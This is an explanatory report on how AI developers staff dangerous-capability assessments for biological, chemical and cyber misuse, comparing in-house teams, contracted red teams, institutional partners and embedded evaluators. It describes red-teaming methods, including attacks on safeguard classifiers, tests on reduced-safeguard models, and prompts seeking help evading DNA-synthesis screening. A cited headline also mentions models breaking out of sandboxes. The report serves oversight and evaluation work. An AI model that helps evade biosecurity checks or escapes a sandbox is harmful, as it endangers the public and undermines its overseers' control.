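# In-house domain teams, contracted red teams and institutional partners in AI misuse research

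## What are the ways to staff a dangerous-capability assessment?

A dangerous-capability assessment is the process of testing an AI model for abilities that could cause severe harm and judging what the results mean. The concern here is misuse, such as someone using the model to make a biological or chemical weapon or to break into the computers that run a power grid. Large AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI assess their models before release and report the tests, results and risk judgments in a system card, a document published with the model.

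Most people who train language models are not virologists and may not be able to tell a wrong answer about growing a virus from a right one. Developers therefore need domain experts, people with professional training in the field where the harm could occur. A developer can employ these experts, pay outsiders for a defined piece of testing, or work with a national laboratory, government institute, think tank or nonprofit. The experts' tasks change considerably over the course of an assessment, and what each arrangement can contribute depends on the task.

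### One assessment, step by step

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. The part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair that covers chemical and biological weapons shows how an assessment works.

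A dangerous-capability assessment begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what route, and what stops them at present. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, each with its own capability threshold (a level of ability that, under the developer's own policy, requires stronger safeguards). A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. For novel weapons, Anthropic takes rare expert talent to be the limiting factor, so a model reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace that talent. The claim that talent is the limiting factor is about biology and chemistry, so it has to come from someone who knows those fields. If it is wrong, every later test measures the wrong thing, however carefully the team runs it.

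Next, the team turns the limiting factor into tasks, using harmless stand-ins where it can. For CB-2, Anthropic's automated tests included designing RNA sequences and predicting how well variants of the shell of AAV, a virus used as a carrier in gene therapy, would package genetic material. Good stand-ins are hard to choose. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the standard worry that a test of knowledge about pathogens may reflect only general microbiology rather than the ability to create a weapon. A statistician can check the scoring of such a test but will struggle to tell which of the two it measures.

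The next step is elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and a computing budget to bring out a model's full ability. A refusal gives little evidence of whether the model could have answered, so testers often work with a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some refusals or filters switched off. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Most of this step is machine-learning engineering, and small choices can change a score. In October 2026, OpenAI corrected a biology result for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported. The evaluator had run the model with web search switched on and the comparison models without it.

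Computers can grade multiple-choice questions, but they are less useful for judging whether a long, plausible plan would work in a laboratory, so developers use human-run tests for that. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic used expert red teaming, in which specialists act as adversaries and look for harmful abilities or weak safeguards. It also ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Uplift is how much using the model improves a person's performance, so a trial needs a comparison with people who work without it. It also needs domain experts to set a realistic task and grade the participants' work.

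The team then compares the evidence with the threshold. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and did not base this on any single score. OpenAI uses more explicit numbers, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of biological tests for its "High" and "Critical" thresholds. These numbers also need interpretation. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved life-science organisations, on biological-risk knowledge, using a test it had built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to Infobae, the model got 78.3% right, just below the indicative 80% line for High capability. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide, the score rose to 85.0%, above the line. OpenAI cautioned that its tests measure specific abilities and do not fully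 examine the capacity to cause biological harm.

The release decision comes last. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor and offered Mythos 5.1 to vetted life-science users. The Frontier Model Forum divides the whole process into a capability assessment and, for a model that crosses a threshold, a later assessment of the safeguards. Managers make the final decision, but they need specialists to say which requests a biology filter should stop and which belong to ordinary research. The nonprofit SecureBio has built a test around this distinction. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the test's 542 prompts, which PhD-level experts wrote and sorted into three tiers, from topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict to benign biology that everyone should be able to ask about.

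### Who employs the experts

An in-house team consists of domain experts the developer employs. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 this way, and outside testers contributed to its risk judgments and launch decisions.

A contracted red team is a firm or a group of individual experts that the developer pays to do a defined piece of testing. Security firms often fill this role. One of them, Irregular, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking ability before its release in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems but solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in the test set.

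An institutional partner is a national laboratory, government institute, think tank or nonprofit that works with developers but has its own mission. Examples include SecureBio and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Federally funded research centres in the United States are an older version of the idea, and they work under special rules against conflicts of interest.

Embedded evaluators fall between in-house teams and institutional partners, because they work inside a developer with access close to an employee's but are employed by an outside organisation. In October 2026 six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, began working this way at Anthropic. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture,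 according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This is the fullest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. METR keeps the six apart from its other staff, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to financial regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect.

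| Arrangement | Who employs the experts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer | Anthropic, for most tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Contracted red team | An outside firm, or the experts themselves | Irregular, for hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Institutional partner | A body with its own mission | SecureBio, for biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation, with desks at the developer | METR, at Anthropic |

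The same organisation can work on different terms in different projects, so the terms can't be inferred from the type of organisation. SecureBio, a nonprofit, supplied part of Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos Preview by helping to build several automated tests, one set of them with the companies Deloitte and Signature Science, according to a summary page titled *SecureBio*. By October 2026 it was checking Anthropic's reasoning, as a reviewer of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, a periodic document in which Anthropic assesses the risk from all its models and practices. A nonprofit can also charge one developer for building a test and then review another developer's work for free.

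Organisations of the same type can also be funded differently. Anthropic pays Faculty, a business of the consulting company Accenture, which it chose in September 2026 to supply embedded evaluators. METR's staff were to do similar work on METR's own funding, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. Government bodies can have mixed funding. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the state and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

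### What developers use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment, and calls them confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun a test, examine whether it measures the right thing, or follow the whole argument from results to conclusion. METR (2026) followed the whole argument in a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI might speed up AI research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other faults, METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and too coarse a set of questions to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk. That section did not cover misuse, but a biologist can review a chapter on weapons in the same way. Such a review is limited because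 the assessor sees only what the documents describe, which may differ from what happens in practice.

Robustness means that the assessor chooses different methods to test the developer's claims. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such exercise in unusual detail. SecureBio used its own benchmarks and had its virologists question the model, and OpenAI supplied versions with different safeguards switched off. SecureBio received access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

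One test used requests for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. OpenAI defends against such requests by training the model to refuse them and by running a separate filter, or classifier, around it. With the filter off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, where previous pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been blocked anyway, and a tester with only the public product could not have found the gap. It would have mattered if someone had bypassed the filter or had approved access without it.

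Supplementation adds skills or staff that the developer lacks. For the same model, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to elicit sensitive ideas about biological threats from a version without safeguards. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details beyond the testing group. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is useful evidence from people whom few companies could keep on staff, but OpenAI set the question, and outsiders can see only the published verdict.

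A developer can combine these functions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, while a model near or past one may also benefit from robustness testing. The Forum's members include the companies under assessment, so this advice probably reflects what developers find workable.

Definitions of "third-party" assessment vary. The Forum applies the term to outside assessors generally, including those the developer has engaged. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), a talk by a doctoral student at MIT, divides evaluation into three types. First-party evaluation is the developer's own testing. Second-party evaluation comes from outsiders who work with the developer, such as the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of red teamers. Third-party evaluation is open to any user, journalist, researcher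 or well-meaning hacker who finds a flaw and reports it. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra would be second-party under Longpre's definition but third-party under the Forum's.

Longpre argues that no internal team can cover every flaw in systems that about a billion people use in dozens of languages, and that the three kinds of evaluation complement one another. This seems right for flaws that show up in ordinary use, but it applies less well to weapons research, where someone with no arrangement with the developer would normally have neither a model with reduced safeguards nor a safe place to report a hazardous finding. Most outside work on misuse is therefore second-party in Longpre's sense, meaning that it is done on terms the developer has agreed to.

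### How to compare the arrangements

Depth, independence, cost and continuity are useful criteria for comparing them. Depth is how much the assessors could find out, which can be judged from their expertise, the model versions and internal data they saw, and the working days they had. For example, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio got four business days with GPT-6 Astra, when under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary.

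An assessor is independent if it is free to reach and publish conclusions the developer would dislike. Evidence of independence includes who chose and paid the assessor, what other business it has with the developer, who could block publication, and whether unwelcome findings have been published. Evidence of cost would be salaries, fees, computing bills, and the hours the developer's staff spend briefing and supervising outsiders.

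Continuity is the ability to carry people, tests and knowledge over from one model to the next. The best evidence of it is a record of the same test run the same way over time. SecureBio has begun to build such a record by regularly running its biology prompts on models from ten developers. In early November 2026, the share of benign questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, a change that a single test at launch would not have shown.

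## What does a permanent in-house biosecurity or cyber team do?

Anthropic and OpenAI both divide their in-house misuse work among several teams. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous abilities in new models. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, by team member Heaton, advertised openings in biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy and the tests that Anthropic's catastrophic-risk policy requires. Safeguards, a separate organisation within Anthropic, develops the policies and filters that limit what users can get from a model. The two groups' work overlaps, because Safeguards' biological safety team also runs capability tests on new models, according to Anthropic's job advertisement for the team's manager, *Research Manager, Biological Safety*.

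OpenAI's main team for this work is Preparedness. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* describes the team's tasks as measuring and predicting what models can do, keeping safeguards adequate, and setting safeguard targets under the company's Preparedness Framework. The specialist who leads biological red teaming belongs to another team, Intelligence and Investigations, which deals with abuse of OpenAI's products.

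These advertisements do not give team sizes. Anthropic prefers candidates for biological safety manager who have built a team "from a small headcount", which may mean the group is still small.

The companies are more open about the backgrounds they want. Anthropic asks for programming skills and a PhD in a life science or equivalent experience in its advertisement for a *Biological Safety Research Scientist*. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in its advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*. But it does not ask for a biology degree in its advertisement for a *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, who is responsible for the scientific validity of its dangerous-capability tests.

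| Role | Employer and team | Background sought |
|---|---|---|
| Research manager, biological safety | Anthropic, Safeguards | Management, programming, machine learning and modern biology; eight years in life sciences preferred |
| Biosafety red teaming specialist | OpenAI, Intelligence and Investigations | Eight years of technical work on weapons-related risks |
| Researcher, biological and chemical risks | OpenAI, Preparedness | Machine-learning engineering or another relevant technical field |
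| Researcher, cybersecurity risks | OpenAI, Preparedness | Deep learning and software engineering; security knowledge "nice to have" |

OpenAI's choice makes sense if the Preparedness jobs mostly involve building datasets, graders and filters. It also means a biologist elsewhere in the company, or outside it, has to judge whether a biological test measures anything dangerous. The pool of candidates for the biological and chemical post is even narrower, because US export controls restrict it to citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum.

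### From threat model to written judgment

In-house teams maintain the threat model and draw on outside experts to write it. In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the Frontier Red Team says it concentrates on biology because a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the material obstacles to making one. The team consulted biodefence experts and acknowledges that governments know more about what hostile groups are planning. OpenAI also used outside specialists in bioweapons and bioterrorism to shape its threat model, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025).

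The team then builds tests around the threat model. Anthropic ran several uplift trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than the internet-only group.

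A written plan is only a rough guide to what someone could do in a laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight participants carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well. With so few participants and such easy procedures, the pilot supported only limited conclusions. Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum.

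Tests also need maintenance. OpenAI wants its researcher to make sure that old tests do not go stale or "silently regress". Updating a test can also shift its results. On the old version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test to suit newer models, the same two models scored 0.55 and 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems fair for such small gaps, but someone has to know the test well enough to judge that.

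Safeguard policy is another large part of the job. OpenAI has advertised a senior post to write its rules on chemical and biological requests, and another for a lead researcher to build the protections that enforce them. At Anthropic, the biological safety team prepares training data for the classifiers that block dangerous requests, then measures how well they withstand attacks and how often they block legitimate scientists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, its classifiers blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's had in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. To loosen a filter safely, a team needs to know which blocked requests were harmless, and this takes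 both domain experts and data on real use.

In-house specialists also manage outside testers. OpenAI's biosafety specialist shapes test plans, finds new experts and judges the quality of their reports. The specialist also runs the strategy for a bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for eligible findings, and leads the final review of the biological risk before OpenAI makes an award. OpenAI has found that most expert red teamers cannot judge how harmful a biology answer is, and that most biologists have little experience of exploiting a model's weaknesses, so it pairs them for its most sophisticated tests. A developer with nobody who understands both biology and red teaming will struggle to tell a serious report from one that sounds alarming but has no substance.

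The team's results end up in a written risk assessment. For each category of catastrophic risk, Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 covers the threat, the relevant models, their abilities and the safeguards, then rates the risk. It separates the risk Anthropic adds to that already posed by other developers' systems from the risk the world would face if every developer behaved like Anthropic. It rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

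### What employees can usually do that outsiders cannot

Employees can test a model many times before it is finished. OpenAI runs Preparedness tests during training to measure a model's abilities early and regularly. Anthropic tests several snapshots, or versions saved at different points in training, and bases its final judgment on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. An outsider who receives one version shortly before launch cannot measure that trend.

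Employees also see more of the systems and data around the model. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, staff run internal tests on the company's own infrastructure, while outside evaluators connect through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers. The biological safety team can compare a classifier's test results with real traffic. Anthropic's risk reports also cover models that the company uses only internally, which outsiders may not know exist.

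An in-house team can also work faster. After SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, it waited a week for updated versions. An employee with access to the training system could test each revision as soon as it was ready, and could take a serious finding to the people who run the filters the same day. Anthropic staff can use an emergency alerting and response system for incidents involving harmful uses of the company's services.

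Embedded evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic now have some of these advantages. Outsiders can also provide continuity if the developer keeps inviting them back. The firm Frontier Design worked on the Mythos 5.1 assessment. It also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and then tested Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Who did the work on Claude Mythos 5.1

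The chemical and biological section of the Mythos 5.1 system card shows how much an in-house assessment can depend on outsiders. Anthropic ran most of the tests and wrote the conclusion, but other organisations built or graded many of the tests.

| Part of the assessment | Anthropic's part | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Organised it and supplied some of the participants | Supplied other participants |
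| Attempt to plan a novel weapon | STEM Fellows at Anthropic took part | None named |
| Exercise on protecting crops | Worked with Frontier Design Group | Frontier Design Group interpreted the results; independent experts graded the plans |
| Automated tests on known weapons | Ran the model | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and the Center for AI Safety helped build them |
| Automated tests on novel biology | Ran the model | Dyno Therapeutics supplied the data and scored the answers |
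| Conclusion on CB-1 and CB-2 | Wrote it | None named |

Mythos 5.1 scored high on most of the automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable ability, and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.221. It did worse on a SecureBio test about evading the checks on DNA orders, meeting every criterion for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in practice.

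Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on novel biology using a dataset of RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics. The model had to predict how well unseen sequences would perform and design better ones. Dyno already had results from 57 people at the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic ran eight attempts and sent the answers to Dyno, which graded them with the rubric it had used for people. Mythos 5.1 matched the best human participants. Because Dyno has never published the sequences, the model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic's staff could not easily have built this test themselves, since it depends on Dyno's private data and years of human results.

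The model was judged to be below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because of the exercises with people. Biologists who red-teamed it gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the score for help at the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's STEM Fellows took part in red teaming for the first time and tried to plan a novel or enhanced agent. The model contributed substantially to the design, but their plans had large gaps. The fellows also found they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

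The crop exercise was more favourable to the model. Five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a plant-disease specialist. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded, and Anthropic agreed, that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise, although specialists still noticed technical problems that others missed.

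Anthropic's staff then had to reconcile these results. They decided that the model's weak ideas, poor strategic judgment, misreadings of the literature and badly calibrated technical advice kept it below the threshold. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the published evidence, found that Anthropic's determination depends mostly on the model's failures in expert and non-expert red teaming.

Participants generally used an earlier snapshot without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that snapshot than in the released version. If so, the evidence that cleared the model may understate its ability. Staff saw similar weaknesses in the released version, which an outsider with only the earlier snapshot could not have checked. Anthropic still says that the problem modestly reduces its confidence. The system card does not give the number of Anthropic employees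 on the expert panel, so readers cannot tell how much of the decisive evidence came from them.

### Conflicts of interest and internal review

In-house assessors work to their employer's release schedule. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. Anthropic may skip expensive methods such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, and the biological results it lists for Claude Opus 5 come from automated tests. This is a sensible use of scarce experts when a model has barely changed, but small changes can accumulate. Anthropic kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which it had judged partly by comparison with Mythos 5.

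In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have put it above that threshold. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions from one exercise without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed the decision. With a flexible judgment, assessors can consider evidence that a fixed score would miss, but their employer's hopes also have more room to influence the answer.

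Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI has said it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model, according to *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*.

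OpenAI also offers equity with its biosafety and cybersecurity jobs, so a delayed release could reduce the value of an assessor's shares. Teams within a company can have conflicting goals too. Anthropic employs other biologists to speed up progress in the life sciences "by an order of magnitude", and strict biology filters can hinder the customers who would use that work.

A recent dispute about a different risk, the acceleration of AI research, shows why outsiders want to check a company's close decisions when they favor the company. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic judged that the model was not doubling the pace of its AI research, which would have crossed a threshold. thezvi objected that the central estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public,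 to disclose that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. This does not show that the shares influenced anyone's judgment.

An honest specialist can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it an uplift score of 0. A company that employed only one of them would have had a confident answer and no sign of the disagreement. Reorganisations make such errors harder to notice because they remove people who remember why a test or threshold was designed as it was. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023 and moved its head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning less than a year later. Other safety executives have since left or changed roles.

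Both companies have internal checks. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the remaining risks and the safeguards before high-risk launches and advises management. A board committee oversees the decisions. The group gives a specialist's conclusion a second review, but its members have the same employer and may not know the biology. Anthropic sends its risk reports to its board, to outside reviewers and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and can elect some of its directors. The trust addresses the worry about shares more directly than another internal committee would, but its members still depend on what staff choose to write down.

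Anthropic's employees can also report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. This helps someone who knows a colleague has hidden a result, but it does much less to counter optimism shared by the whole team. A developer also needs people who are willing and able to argue about the evidence. Anthropic says the size of the biological risk is a matter of "healthy debate" among its staff.

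### Keeping skills current

A virologist who joins an AI company may stop working in a laboratory, and a security researcher may stop working on live systems. Reading can keep their factual knowledge up to date, but practical knowledge is harder to maintain. Anthropic gives the example of recognising the subtle visual cues that show when a reaction is ready. Equipment also changes, so an assessor who left the laboratory years ago might underestimate a risk by assuming a step is still difficult when a new kit has made it easy.

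Security staff can practise on real software, which keeps them in contact with current code and the people who defend it. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that his team had worked with Anthropic all year to find and fix flaws using successive Claude models.

Biologists have fewer opportunities of this kind inside an AI company. Anthropic expects its biological safety manager to follow developments in the field, and OpenAI wants a biosafety specialist with long experience, but neither job advertisement includes laboratory time. Developers could rotate biologists through university or public-health laboratories, or hire some for fixed terms. Laboratory studies in which beginners try harmless procedures would also help, since the staff who design and watch them can see which steps beginners now find easy.

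## What do developers buy from contracted red teams and expert networks?

A developer whose own biologists have stopped doing laboratory work can hire people who still do it. Signature Science, a company that has helped build tests for Anthropic, sells the time of practising chemists and biologists and the use of its laboratories. Its *AI Safety & Performance Consultation Services* lists red teaming, question writing, grading rubrics, human uplift studies and laboratory checks of AI-designed experiments as separate services. Developers also buy them separately, and most of their contracts fall into four types.

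| Purchase | What the developer receives | Recent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts' time | Conversations with the model, ratings and written judgments | Virologists, chemists and biosecurity researchers, for Anthropic |
| A test | Tasks, a grading rubric and sometimes the grading | Deloitte, Signature Science and Dyno Therapeutics, for Anthropic |
| A study with people | Participants, graders or an analysis of the results | Frontier Design Group, Deloitte, SepalAI and Mercor, for Anthropic |
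| An attack on safeguards, or a hacking test | Attacks that worked, or a record of what the model broke into | Irregular, for OpenAI |

Faculty does not fit the table, because its contract with Anthropic is for embedded evaluators.

### Individual experts who probe a model

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI plans its work with outside testers. OpenAI's staff choose the first risks to test, because they have seen the early results and know what is new in the model. Those risks then determine who should be on the team. OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, a language model, but was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias for DALL-E 3, an image generator. The testers can come from universities, specialist firms or the OpenAI Red Teaming Network,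 a pool of outside experts. Once they start, they can add risks that the staff missed.

OpenAI also has to decide which version of the model contracted testers see. A version without safety training gives an early idea of the model's abilities, but it is awkward to use and may lack abilities that later training brings out. A nearly finished version lets testers try the refusals and filters, though it may not have the monitoring and enforcement that surround the public product. Only the released product is complete, and by then users have it too. Early versions are therefore suited to testing for dangerous abilities and late ones to testing safeguards, but findings from an early version may be out of date by release.

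Experts looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while those testing a known risk may get a threat model and a fixed format for their findings. OpenAI has given testers the ordinary product, an API for sending many requests automatically, and a rating platform that shows several answers side by side. A typical report on a finding includes the prompt, the answer, the type of risk, and a severity rating with reasons.

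Anthropic used a structured version of this method for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. More than a dozen specialists worked through the stages of an imagined attack with the model. They rated its uplift from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3, then scored eight abilities that had limited earlier models. Under Anthropic's published rule, a median uplift score of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and a 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three, would be a sign of plausible CB-2 ability. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. The rule makes the verdict easier to check, but chance can strongly affect the scores of such a small panel. One expert also warned that the model might seem most helpful on subjects unfamiliar to its users, because they cannot see its mistakes there.

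After the experts finish, OpenAI tries to turn their findings into automated tests. Staff first decide whether an answer broke an existing policy or whether the policy needs to change. They can then use the experts' prompts to generate more. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 generated more prompts from the originals, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. OpenAI could then easily repeat the test on later versions. Red teamers also discovered that GPT-4o, a model that could speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident, and OpenAI built tests to detect this. This approach works well when a computer can recognise the bad behaviour, which is much harder when the output is a long scientific plan.

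### Firms that build tests

A developer that wants a new biology test agrees with a firm on which ability to measure. The firm writes the tasks and a rubric, and either the firm or the developer grades the model's answers. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes how two firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, ran 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats on an open model they did not name. After removing refusals and nonsensical answers, they had 942 left to grade.

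The 15 graders included microbiologists, biodefence specialists and people who knew how hostile groups run covert operations. Each received roughly 200 to 400 answers and rated them for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and the likelihood that an ordinary user would accept them. Three graders used a prototype rating tool that skipped some items, and eventually switched to the older tool. A developer that built its own test would have to solve such problems itself.

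The firms argue that most existing tests check only whether a model gives correct answers, ignore the non-biological parts of an attack, and don't compare the model with an ordinary web search. The criticism is reasonable, though the firms have a competing product. Their method costs more because people have to grade its open-ended answers.

Automated grading of scientific work can be wrong. Anthropic found that the scorer for SecureBio's test about DNA orders could reject approaches that might be valid and pass designs that would not produce a working virus.

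### Firms that run studies with people

An uplift study needs participants, training, an ethics review, a secure place to work and graders who do not know which participants had the model. A developer can buy these from one firm or several. In Anthropic's 2025 trial on planning a biological weapon, SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, in groups of eight to ten, and Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

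The finished report may contain the firm's interpretation as well as its data, as with Frontier Design Group's crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but this was their own impression, and the exercise had no control group working without it.

### Firms that attack safeguards or test hacking

To test safeguards, the developer gives the contracted firm a version of the model with its protections switched on and defines what counts as a failure. The firm tries to get a forbidden answer, reports what worked, and may try again after the developer has made repairs. In 2025, internal teams and outside partners both tested the classifiers that Anthropic uses against weapons requests. Anthropic used the same mix in June 2026 to test the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable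 5.1. After a model's release, Anthropic also pays vendors to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials and signs that someone has defeated its filters.

A hacking test instead measures the model's ability. The firm sets up software or a simulated network, gives the model a target and records whether it gets in. Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way. The result is usually easier to verify than a biologist's opinion of a plan, but the firm has to keep the model from reaching real systems.

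### History: Anthropic's biology project of 2023

Anthropic's first large contract in this field began as a pilot. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model. That averages only about six hours a week. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered the public version. They defined which information would be dangerous, learned how to get it from the model and judged the answers.

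They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed information at an expert level. In most areas this was infrequent, but larger models did better. Anthropic thought the effect on a malicious user was probably small at the time but could become serious within two to three years. The project also led to changes in training that reduced harmful answers and to filters on Anthropic's public model.

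Anthropic did not name the experts, but one supplier, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has described its work. Gryphon had been working with AI developers since February 2023, and its founder told a US Senate forum that Anthropic had approached it first. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, says his staff wrote several dozen questions covering the path to a biological weapon and asked each at least ten times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes but answered almost every question correctly at least once.

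Gryphon also put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions simulating models from several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk. This is a good reason to repeat a contract, or to keep the questions so that the developer's own staff can ask them again.

Anthropic later hired Gryphon to help decide what to test. Gryphon held workshops in which more than 20 biosecurity experts described ways someone might misuse biology and the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent it. Anthropic could use the results to train its models not to help with such misuse.

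### History: OpenAI's study of 100 people in 2024

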